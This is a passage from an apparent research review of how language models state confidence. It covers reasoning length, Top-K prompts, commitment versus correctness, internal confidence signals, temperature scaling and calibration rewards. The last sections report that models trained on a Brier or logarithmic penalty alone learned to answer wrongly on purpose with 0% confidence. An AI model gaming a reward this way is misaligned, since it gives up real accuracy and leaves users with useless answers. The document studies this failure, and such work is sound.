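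Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a search tool raised its accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3% and reduced its overestimate from 0.27 to 0.10. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the model lacked information more than reasoning. However, much of the gain could come from looking up the labels, because the published reports print the label right after each statement.

### Questions a model always gets wrong

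*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for confidence in their own answers on five datasets, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points from the lowest level of reasoning to the highest. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more.

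Mei and colleagues also compared four reasoning models across the five datasets and found that ECE was generally lower where accuracy was higher. The correlation between accuracy and ECE ranged from −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to −0.69 for Claude. Uniformly high confidence produces this pattern, as it did with CoT prompts. A CoT prompt and a Top-K prompt with five guesses gave about the same average accuracy and calibration as a plain request, probably because these models reason at length without being told to.

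The paper's abstract nevertheless states that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. One piece of evidence is that the models stated 85% to 100% confidence in more of their answers at higher levels of reasoning, while accuracy fell among the answers given with 90% to 95% confidence. Another is that ECE rose on questions the models answered wrongly at all three levels, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between the lowest level and the highest.

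The result for these questions needs care. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, and ECE becomes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{c}_b - 0\bigr| = \bar{c}.$$

On questions that a model gets wrong both with and without more reasoning, ECE equals mean confidence, so any increase in confidence makes it worse. Selecting only these questions also leaves out every question that more reasoning corrected. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 50 right, for an ECE of 0.40. With more reasoning, it corrects 30 of its mistakes and states 95% confidence on every question, for an ECE of 0.15. On the 20 questions it gets wrong both times, ECE rises from 0.90 to 0.95, although calibration on the whole set improves greatly.

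Selecting only questions that a model always gets right would create the opposite bias. ECE would equal $1-\bar{c}$, so every increase in confidence would look like an improvement.

The increase in confidence on wrong answers is still harmful, because users who receive those answers see a higher number beside them. But wrong answers alone can't show the net effect of reasoning. If o3-mini's average confidence in right answers rose by more than 7 points, for example, its average confidence would separate right from wrong answers better than before.

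### When the model does not have the answer

SimpleQA mostly asks for isolated facts, and reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* expresses this limit mathematically. Consider a fact with $m$ equally likely answers that nobody could infer from other facts, and let $I$ be the information about the right answer that the model acquired in training. However long the model reasons without outside sources, its probability of error is at least

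$$1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

When a model has no information about a question with 1,000 possible answers, the lower bound on its error rate is about 90%. The bound is loose, since guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Accuracy can barely rise on such a question, so any increase in confidence widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. The bound does not predict whether confidence will increase.

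The study tested 14 reasoning models, without search, on three sets of factual questions. It lengthened their reasoning by raising an effort setting, enlarging a token budget, or adding "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped. Most models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The study did not collect stated confidence, but declining to answer is a rough sign of low confidence.

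Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5 as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort.

Other models became more cautious when they reasoned for longer. Repeatedly adding "Wait" tripled the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning and lowered its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by more than 12 percentage points. Almost nine in ten of the mistakes it avoided became refusals to answer rather than right answers. Grok-3 mini changed in the same way, but less.

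A test with GPT-5 mini comes closest to isolating the effect of missing knowledge. The model attempted the same 200 research questions, which required hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, almost 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The difference came from access to evidence.

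Some reasoning was still better than none for most models. On SimpleQA, moving from minimal reasoning to about 480 tokens raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and reduced its wrong answers from 24.5% to 14.9%. Qwen3-8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions correctly with or without reasoning, but reasoning cut its wrong answers from 77.1% to 30.0%, apparently by helping it identify questions it could not answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, attempted many more questions with reasoning and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

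### Early commitment and one-sided support

One trace from gpt-oss-20b suggests how longer reasoning could create false confidence. The model was asked what year an artificial intelligence society honoured a researcher. At low reasoning effort, it considers a few possibilities and declines to answer. At high effort, it proposes "maybe in 2005", mentions checking the researcher's CV and the society's website, neither of which it can access, and becomes "fairly sure it's 2005", which is wrong. The study calls this pattern confirmation bias.

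More reasoning may make a model more overconfident if it picks a candidate answer early. Because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far, it then tends to write things that fit that candidate. If its stated confidence depends on how well the trace supports the answer, confidence rises with length even when the candidate is wrong. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls this "hypothesis lock-in" and predicts that ECE first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. The paper's experiment does not support that prediction, because ECE was lowest with the most reasoning, and the experiment used only 47 questions, with more than half of the responses invalid.

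Bayes' rule shows why such support should not count. After a piece of evidence $e$, the odds that answer $A$ is right should be

$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(\text{not }A\mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

A model that invents details to fit its answer would write them whether the answer was right or wrong. The details then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's confidence. If the model instead treats each detail as doubling the odds that its answer is right, five details raise its confidence from 50% to 97%. A useful check must be able to fail when the answer is wrong, as substituting a solution back into an equation usually does.

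Useful checking should raise confidence more on right answers than on wrong ones, so AUROC should improve as the trace gets longer. It should also make the model change wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Reasoning that only supports the answer the model already has would raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike and leave most answers unchanged. In the traces that Yoon and colleagues cut short, AUROC rose as the reasoning went on, which resembles useful checking. A more direct test would be to insert a wrong candidate answer early in a trace and measure how often the model later rejects it.

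*Test-Time Scaling* measures early commitment, but the result is hard to interpret. In gpt-oss-20b's wrong responses on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared about three times later in tokens. The percentage fell because the text after the answer grew even more. The measurement also covers only wrong answers, and right answers might recur just as often.

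Mei and colleagues tested whether prompting could make models check reasoning more critically. They gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for its confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly raised average ECE. Asking the copy to identify the flaws in the reasoning lowered average ECE, especially on SimpleQA. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

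The improvement fits the idea that ordinary reasoning supports its own conclusion too readily. But a prompt that assumes the reasoning is flawed may lower confidence in both good and bad reasoning, which would also reduce ECE in an overconfident model. Measuring AUROC before and after the second pass would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Finding every solution

Early commitment is especially harmful when a task requires many answers. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built 1,700 such problems. In some, the model has to list every course timetable that avoids clashes, and in others, every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. A program found all the solutions in advance, so the researchers could compare the model's stated confidence in its answer with its recall, the share of solutions it listed.

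One study compared three chat models, prompted to think step by step, with three reasoning models. On timetable problems, all three chat models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78. Their confidence stayed high on more complex problems even as recall fell. The reasoning models found more solutions and lowered their confidence as the problems got harder. OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECE below 0.10, but the two open reasoning models remained above 0.56. Only one of the three pairs, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, compared two modes of the same model.

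The models may not have been estimating recall. The prompt asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", which could mean confidence that the listed solutions are valid or that the list is complete. If Qwen3-8B was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on the subset problems with thinking on was about 90%. That is close to the share of its listed subsets that were correct, 86%, though it found only 21% of all the subsets. On timetables, its mean confidence of about 87% was too high on either reading, because only 55% of the solutions it listed were valid and it found only 10% of all solutions.

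Models were less confident when their traces were longer, but that could be because hard problems both take longer to reason through and make models less confident. Guan and colleagues ran a better test by interrupting the reasoning models at set points and making them answer. More rounds of reflection raised recall and lowered confidence. They also added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the chat models' answers, which improved recall and slightly reduced overconfidence. Unlike "Wait" alone, this prompt gives the model something specific to look for.

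Pooling the answers from 32 separate traces found solutions that a single trace missed, raising Qwen3-8B's recall on timetables from 10% to 50% and lowering its ECE from 0.77 to 0.64. This fits the idea that a single trace explores only a few of the available paths, although pooling uses 32 times as many traces.

A changed answer doesn't show that a model has checked its original one. When Guan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to reconsider its timetables, 99% of its errors disappeared from the new answer, along with 93% of its correct solutions.

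### Which differences explain the results?

The table compares the main tests by whether the model had the knowledge it needed, whether accuracy improved, and how reasoning length was determined. The judgments about knowledge are partly inferred from the tasks.

| Task and models | Knowledge available | Accuracy with more reasoning | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Partly | Rose slightly, then fell | Imposed | Higher estimates relative to experts |
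| GPQA, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 | Often | Rose by 10.8 points | Imposed | Lower ECE |
| SimpleQA, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 | Often missing | Rose slightly | Imposed | Higher ECE |
| Research questions without search, GPT-5 mini | Often missing | Unchanged | Imposed | More wrong answers |
| Research questions with search, GPT-5 mini | Retrievable | Rose by 11.8 points | Imposed | Fewer wrong answers |
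| Timetables, three pairs of models | All in the prompt | Recall rose | Mostly chosen by the model | Lower ECE |

More reasoning helps calibration most clearly when it can also produce more correct answers. This explains why the same two models improved on GPQA and got worse on SimpleQA. It also fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose distilled model became much better calibrated on mathematics and logic puzzles but not on hard factual questions.

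Much of the conflict with Yoon and colleagues also disappears. Lacombe and colleagues measured a different kind of confidence, and the increase in confidence on questions that models always get wrong is compatible with better calibration overall. Yoon and colleagues mostly let the model decide when to stop reasoning, and calibration did not reliably improve when they extended finished traces with "Wait". Reasoning can therefore improve calibration even if forcing the model to continue does not. Separately, a reasoning budget that is too small can cut the model off before it has weighed the alternatives.

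Results on factual questions conflict. On TriviaQA, reasoning barely changed accuracy in the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, but it usually improved calibration. On SimpleQA, accuracy was also nearly flat for o3-mini and Claude, but ECE rose. The difference could be due to SimpleQA being much harder, or to the studies using different models and ways of stating confidence. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the direction of the change, since longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b attempt more of the SimpleQA questions and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B attempt fewer.

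The effect of extra reasoning on discrimination is also unsettled. The studies in the table measured ECE, average confidence or the rate of wrong answers, but not AUROC. On SimpleQA, for example, extra reasoning could have raised confidence equally on right and wrong answers, or more on the right ones, which would make mistakes easier to find.

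## What is a model reporting when it states its confidence?

A prompt can improve a model's stated confidence only by changing whatever produces the number. When a model writes "Canberra, 90%", the 90% may estimate the chance that the answer is true. It may instead reflect commitment, meaning how likely the model is to keep the answer when given a chance to withdraw it. Or the model may be imitating how people state confidence, while using little of its information about Canberra.

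If a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, listing alternatives and reasoning should improve calibration whenever they bring up new evidence, and it should not matter who proposed the answer. If it reflects the model's commitment to an answer, rival answers should help most before the model settles on one, and reasoning that only defends an answer should raise confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the model is imitating how people state confidence, the wording of the request and the scale should matter more than the evidence. A Top-K prompt might then lower confidence simply because the probabilities in a written list usually add up to about 100%.

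### Separating commitment from correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts an experiment on rodents. In the original, an animal goes left or right depending on a mixture of odours, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. In Kumaran's version, a model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no hint of what comes next. It then sees its answer again and either commits to it, which sends it to a fictitious user, or withdraws it and replies "I don't know".

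Kumaran measured how well the same ratings predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The AUROC for commitment is the chance that a random answer the model kept had higher confidence than a random answer it withdrew.

Kumaran tested four models without long reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, and Qwen3 235B with thinking off. Each model answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and stated its confidence as one of ten labels or as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran compared these statements with the token probabilities of the answer options after temperature scaling.

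| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The median for numerical confidence excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

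A positive gap doesn't prove that the stated confidence reflects anything besides the model's estimate that its answer is correct. In the earlier ten-question example, the model states 80% on half its answers and 40% on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness. If it then keeps every 80% answer and withdraws every 40% answer, the AUROC for commitment is 1, so the gap is 0.29, larger than any in the table.

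Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, and tested what was left. He argues that the remainder should predict neither outcome if stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence behind the answer. The table gives median AUROCs, using confidence labels.

| Part of the score | Predicts commitment | Predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
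| Stated confidence, with token probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, but it identified right answers no better than chance. The result held when Kumaran also controlled for question difficulty and whether the answer was right. The gap between stated confidence and token probability also persisted when he removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt that asked models to commit or withdraw.

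The number could still be a mistaken estimate of whether the answer is correct. A model that overrates every familiar-sounding answer would state high confidence in such an answer and later stand by it for the same reason. The error would then predict the model's decision but not correctness, which is the pattern in the table. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. He claims only that the number follows the model's later behaviour more closely than it follows correctness.

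Four reasoning models gave similar results: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B, and Qwen3 235B with thinking on. They were tested on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, a hard subset of SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that they answered in their own words. The models had access to their reasoning traces both when rating their confidence and when deciding whether to commit. Long reasoning did not remove the gap, which was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of +0.16.

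The comparison with token probability is weaker for these models. Kumaran could compute it in only seven combinations, and stated confidence was better at identifying right answers in four of them. As with CoT prompts, the probability of the final answer reflects little of the doubt earlier in the reasoning, so removing it from stated confidence does not control well for evidence.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

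If stated confidence reflects commitment, a model should rate an answer higher when the answer appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this on six open chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They placed each of the four options from MMLU multiple-choice questions in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's reply.

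| Confidence measure | Mean increase in confidence | Range across models | Mean increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.0 to 31.2 | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 to 35.4 | 0.179 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 2.5 to 46.1 | 0.261 |

The abstract reports "up to 26% higher confidence" and an improvement in calibration of up to 26%. Both figures are percentage points, averaged over the six models for the measure with the largest effect. The relative changes can be larger. With P(True), the ratings of a question's four options added up to about 135% when the user supplied the answers and 198% when the answers appeared to come from the model, an increase of nearly half. The total should be 100% because only one option is right, so the models were overconfident even in the user's answers.

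Most of the improvement in calibration comes from lower average confidence. When models gave confidence as percentages or phrases, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did. Three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost any overall drop in confidence would have reduced ECE. The study doesn't report AUROC, but its plot of individual ratings includes wrong answers that models rated near zero when they appeared in the user's message and as high as 60% when they appeared in the model's own reply. Placing answers in the user's message may therefore also help reveal some errors.

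In the MMLU test, the answers presented as the models' own were not ones they had chosen. This isolates the effect of apparent authorship, but it also makes a reasonable inference look like a bias. An answer a model chose is normally more likely to be right than an option picked at random, so authorship is usually some evidence of correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model trusts its own process for generating answers.

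The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, where average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for the model's own answers, depending on the dataset and measure. For GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice MMLU, the increase was 7.6 points with P(True), 11.2 with percentages and 22.2 with phrases. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers.

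The two prompts also differed in that one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the user's version put everything in a single message. But a separate experiment makes it more likely that authorship itself matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. This effect disappeared when the researchers presented the answer as another model's.

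### How confidence becomes a number

Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token at each layer. One method is to train a probe, a simple model that uses the activations to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

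In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used both methods to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or forms it automatically after answering and retrieves it later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions without step-by-step reasoning.

Their interventions support the retrieval explanation. At the line break right after the answer, they added a pattern of activations associated with high or low confidence, and the model's rating rose or fell accordingly. The same change one token later had no effect. In another test, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had low confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

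Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the final position in the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from accessing earlier text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% when the prompt was short but had no effect when it was longer, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. They regard retrieval as the main route to a rating, but not necessarily the only one.

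The stored information includes more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This part of the evidence is correlational. It fits an earlier finding in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) that confidence based on token probabilities correlates weakly with stated confidence, and that how strongly they correlate depends on the dataset.

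In the later study of commitment, Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 at the same position, before the model was told it could withdraw its answer. A probe predicted whether the model would keep or withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The readiness to commit therefore seems to form mostly after the model has produced an answer. The activation directions that predicted the decision and correctness were almost perpendicular. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found much the same for stated confidence and accuracy.

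Kumaran then took the direction associated with stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and added the rest to the activations at the point where Gemma 4 decides whether to commit to an answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withdraw more answers, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already kept about 85% of its answers. Confidence and commitment therefore depend partly on the same internal mechanisms in this model, though the experiment doesn't show that the stated number itself causes the decision.

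Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two 3-billion-parameter models for the components that inflate confidence in wrong answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, changed nothing else, and selected cases in which the model's tendency to give high confidence numbers then fell sharply. In these cases, the model tended to give its own wrong answer higher confidence than the correct one. Either commitment to its answer or a mistaken estimate of its accuracy could explain this.

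The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers. Disabling 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases. Interventions on ten components also improved calibration across whole datasets. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing their activations with averages lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. But a model that is right 20% of the time would get almost the same Brier score, 0.16, by stating 20% for every answer. A milder intervention gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

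Training can change how this internal information becomes a number. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for accurate confidence and compared it with the original. At the position of the confidence digit, the overall structure of the activations was almost the same in both models at every layer. The researchers also read off a confidence number from each layer. In the original model, the late layers gave high numbers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they gave low numbers for many wrong answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of confidence, and that training made the final step from signal to number more selective.

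Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. Its activations diverged increasingly from the original model's in the late layers, so learning the marker changed the model internally more than learning to state confidence did. Both findings come from comparing models before and after training. In their one intervention, they replaced activations at a single position. This had almost no effect at the confidence digit and more at random positions in the reasoning, which suggests that confidence draws on the whole trace. They call this evidence suggestive. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar in the reasoning model Magistral, where information about confidence was spread across the trace as well as stored after the answer.

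### Imitation of human language

Even if a model has a useful internal signal, it must learn from text which numbers express it. Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and people also favor round numbers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that added phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" to prompts. Accuracy varied greatly with the phrase and fell when the phrase expressed high certainty. This suggested that models had learned how people use such phrases, but not how the phrases relate to being right.

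Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace models' stated confidence to training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the number given. They estimated a text's influence by how similarly training on it and training on the confidence statement would change the model's parameters. They then compared the two groups with a ratio, which is above 1 when texts about the subject usually had more influence than generic texts about confidence.

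The ratio was 1.42 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model but 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter one, so only the larger model fits the imitation account. These ratios are estimates, because nobody retrained the models without the texts. When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (1.41 and 0.75). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the ratio mostly reflects the question and the wording of the request, and does little to explain why the model gave 90% rather than 60%.

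Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because changing a model's activations after it answers changes its confidence rating even when the text stays the same. But imitation could still affect how the model uses the rating scale. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested were better calibrated with labelled ranges than with plain numbers on the same factual questions. The format shouldn't change what a model knows, so the difference may come from how the model learned to use the words and numbers in each format.

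### Testing the explanations

If stated confidence tracks commitment, listing rival answers before the model commits should help more than listing them afterwards. None of these studies tested this directly by keeping the answer and its rivals the same and changing only their order. The closest evidence is that the two-stage Top-K prompt, which shows the model its full list before asking for probabilities, did no better overall than the one-stage form. That would make sense if the model had already stored its confidence in the first guess when it wrote that guess, since activations at that point can't reflect later text.

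Two other results are consistent with this. Showing Llama 3.1 70B other candidates raised its P(True) for answers it had already given. AUROC fell when Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives from reasoning that came before the answer. But these experiments used different models and measures, and removing the alternatives also removed evidence against the answer.

Rewriting the same traces to keep only the case for the answer made calibration worse, which gives some support to the prediction that one-sided reasoning raises confidence. But this result fits equally well whether the model is reporting how likely the answer is to be true or how committed it is to that answer. A better test would fix the answer first, then have the model write either a defence of it or a balanced review. Tian and colleagues asked for reasoning between the guess and the probability but did not compare defences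 with balanced reviews.

The effect of authorship has been tested most directly, and the results suggest that a model's stated confidence reflects commitment to the answer it gave, or at least a habit of trusting its own answers. Moving the answer to a new conversation may not remove this effect, since the new instances that Mei and colleagues questioned neutrally were on average no better calibrated. However, those instances still read the original argument for the answer, which may have persuaded them.

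Varying the penalty for wrong answers could show whether a model's stated confidence is a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right or an expression of readiness to commit to an answer. If the model learns of a heavy penalty before it states its confidence, it should withdraw more answers under either explanation. Its stated confidence should fall if that number expresses readiness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates the chance of being right. Kumaran varied how strongly the prompt urged caution, but only after the models had stated their confidence, so his results can't settle the question.

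## Do these prompts still help once scores are corrected or models are trained for calibration?

A Top-K prompt mainly lowers average confidence. Anyone with a set of questions and known answers can do the same by rescaling the confidence from a plain prompt. If the rescaled scores are just as good, the extra guesses in a Top-K response use more tokens, and sometimes reduce accuracy, with no benefit. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence during training may also make the wording of the prompt irrelevant.

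### Temperature scaling in 2023

In 2023, Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the confidence scores of the five chat models they studied. They split each dataset into five parts, fitted a temperature on one part and measured calibration on the other four. They repeated this for each part and averaged the results. The table shows the ECE after scaling for one, two and four guesses.

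| Model | TriviaQA (1 / 2 / 4) | SciQ (1 / 2 / 4) | TruthfulQA (1 / 2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.076 / 0.053 / 0.057 | 0.084 / 0.050 / 0.051 | 0.256 / 0.115 / 0.189 |
| GPT-4 | 0.038 / 0.034 / 0.039 | 0.084 / 0.048 / 0.059 | 0.156 / 0.112 / 0.144 |
| Claude 1 | 0.059 / 0.047 / 0.079 | 0.103 / 0.040 / 0.057 | 0.134 / 0.085 / 0.105 |
| Claude 2 | 0.071 / 0.054 / 0.063 | 0.054 / 0.041 / 0.052 | 0.115 / 0.085 / 0.075 |
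| Llama 2 70B | 0.067 / 0.073 / 0.079 | 0.053 / 0.032 / 0.043 | 0.172 / 0.037 / 0.102 |

For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE by 0.169 before scaling but by only 0.033 after it. Before scaling, four guesses gave every model its lowest ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but after scaling, two guesses gave the lowest ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. A single fitted number could therefore replace the extra reduction in confidence from the third and fourth guesses.

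On TruthfulQA, two guesses still worked clearly better than one. GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.115 with two guesses and 0.256 with one, and the other four models also did better with two.

Some of this lead may come from the limits of temperature scaling. A single temperature can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. It also leaves a confidence of exactly 100% unchanged, because the probability of being wrong is then zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. With one guess, GPT-3.5's Brier score on TruthfulQA was 0.322 even after scaling, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time. Asking for a second guess may have helped by moving some of these confidences to values the temperature could adjust.

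A more flexible correction supports this reading. Tian and colleagues also asked for a single guess with a phrase such as "Likely" to express confidence, and replaced each phrase with the accuracy of the answers given with it on four fifths of the questions. On the remaining TruthfulQA questions, this gave an ECE of 0.125 for GPT-3.5 and 0.082 for GPT-4, compared with 0.115 and 0.112 for two guesses with a fitted temperature. With the more flexible correction, a single guess was about as well calibrated as two, although the correction used four times as many labelled questions.

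Extra guesses did not consistently improve the Brier score after scaling. Four guesses scored better than a single guess in nine of the 15 combinations. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the score worsened from 0.165 with one guess to 0.185 with either two or four.

### When labelled questions are missing

These results show temperature scaling under favourable conditions, since Tian and colleagues used some SciQ questions to correct confidence on other SciQ questions. A company deploying a model may not know the right answers to its customers' questions, or what they will ask in the future.

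Asking for four guesses requires no labelled questions, unlike correcting the scores, and it was a reasonable substitute for correction in some cases but a poor one in others. On SciQ, four guesses without correction had a lower ECE than one guess with correction for GPT-3.5 (0.065 against 0.084), GPT-4 (0.056 against 0.084) and Claude 2 (0.048 against 0.054), but a higher ECE for Claude 1 and Llama 2. On TruthfulQA, only GPT-3.5 did better with four uncorrected guesses.

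A correction fitted on one kind of question can also worsen calibration on another. In the earlier ten-question example, temperature scaling turned every 90% into 60%. If the model gives 90% confidence on trivia questions and gets 90% of them right, the same correction would make its confidence 30 points too low.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found this kind of failure in more elaborate corrections. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, then trained separate predictors to estimate whether its answers were right. One predictor, a second language model, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.24 on six other datasets. Another, a simple probe of the Qwen model's activations, had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.38 on the other six.

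Another of their predictors had an ECE of 0.63 on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, 80% of which the model answered correctly. The predictor's average confidence must have been far too low, probably about 17%. Damani and colleagues had trained it on questions from which they often removed the paragraphs needed for an answer, so it had learned to predict many mistakes.

These predictors have many more adjustable parameters than temperature scaling and may depend more on the questions used to fit them, so the experiment doesn't show how badly temperature scaling would transfer. The effect of a prompt can also depend on the questions, since asking for more guesses sometimes made models underconfident on easy ones.

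### A reward for accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to be calibrated. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, whatever confidence the model states.

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

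$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If a given answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$, so for a fixed answer the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.27 when it states 90%.

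Under this formula, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because its expected reward with honest confidence is $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

Without the reward for correctness, the model could do best by being wrong on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets no Brier penalty, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.24. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect.

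Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. When it is combined with the same reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than a sincere attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy task with five possible outcomes, a model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't show this behavior and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

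### Results in and outside the training domain

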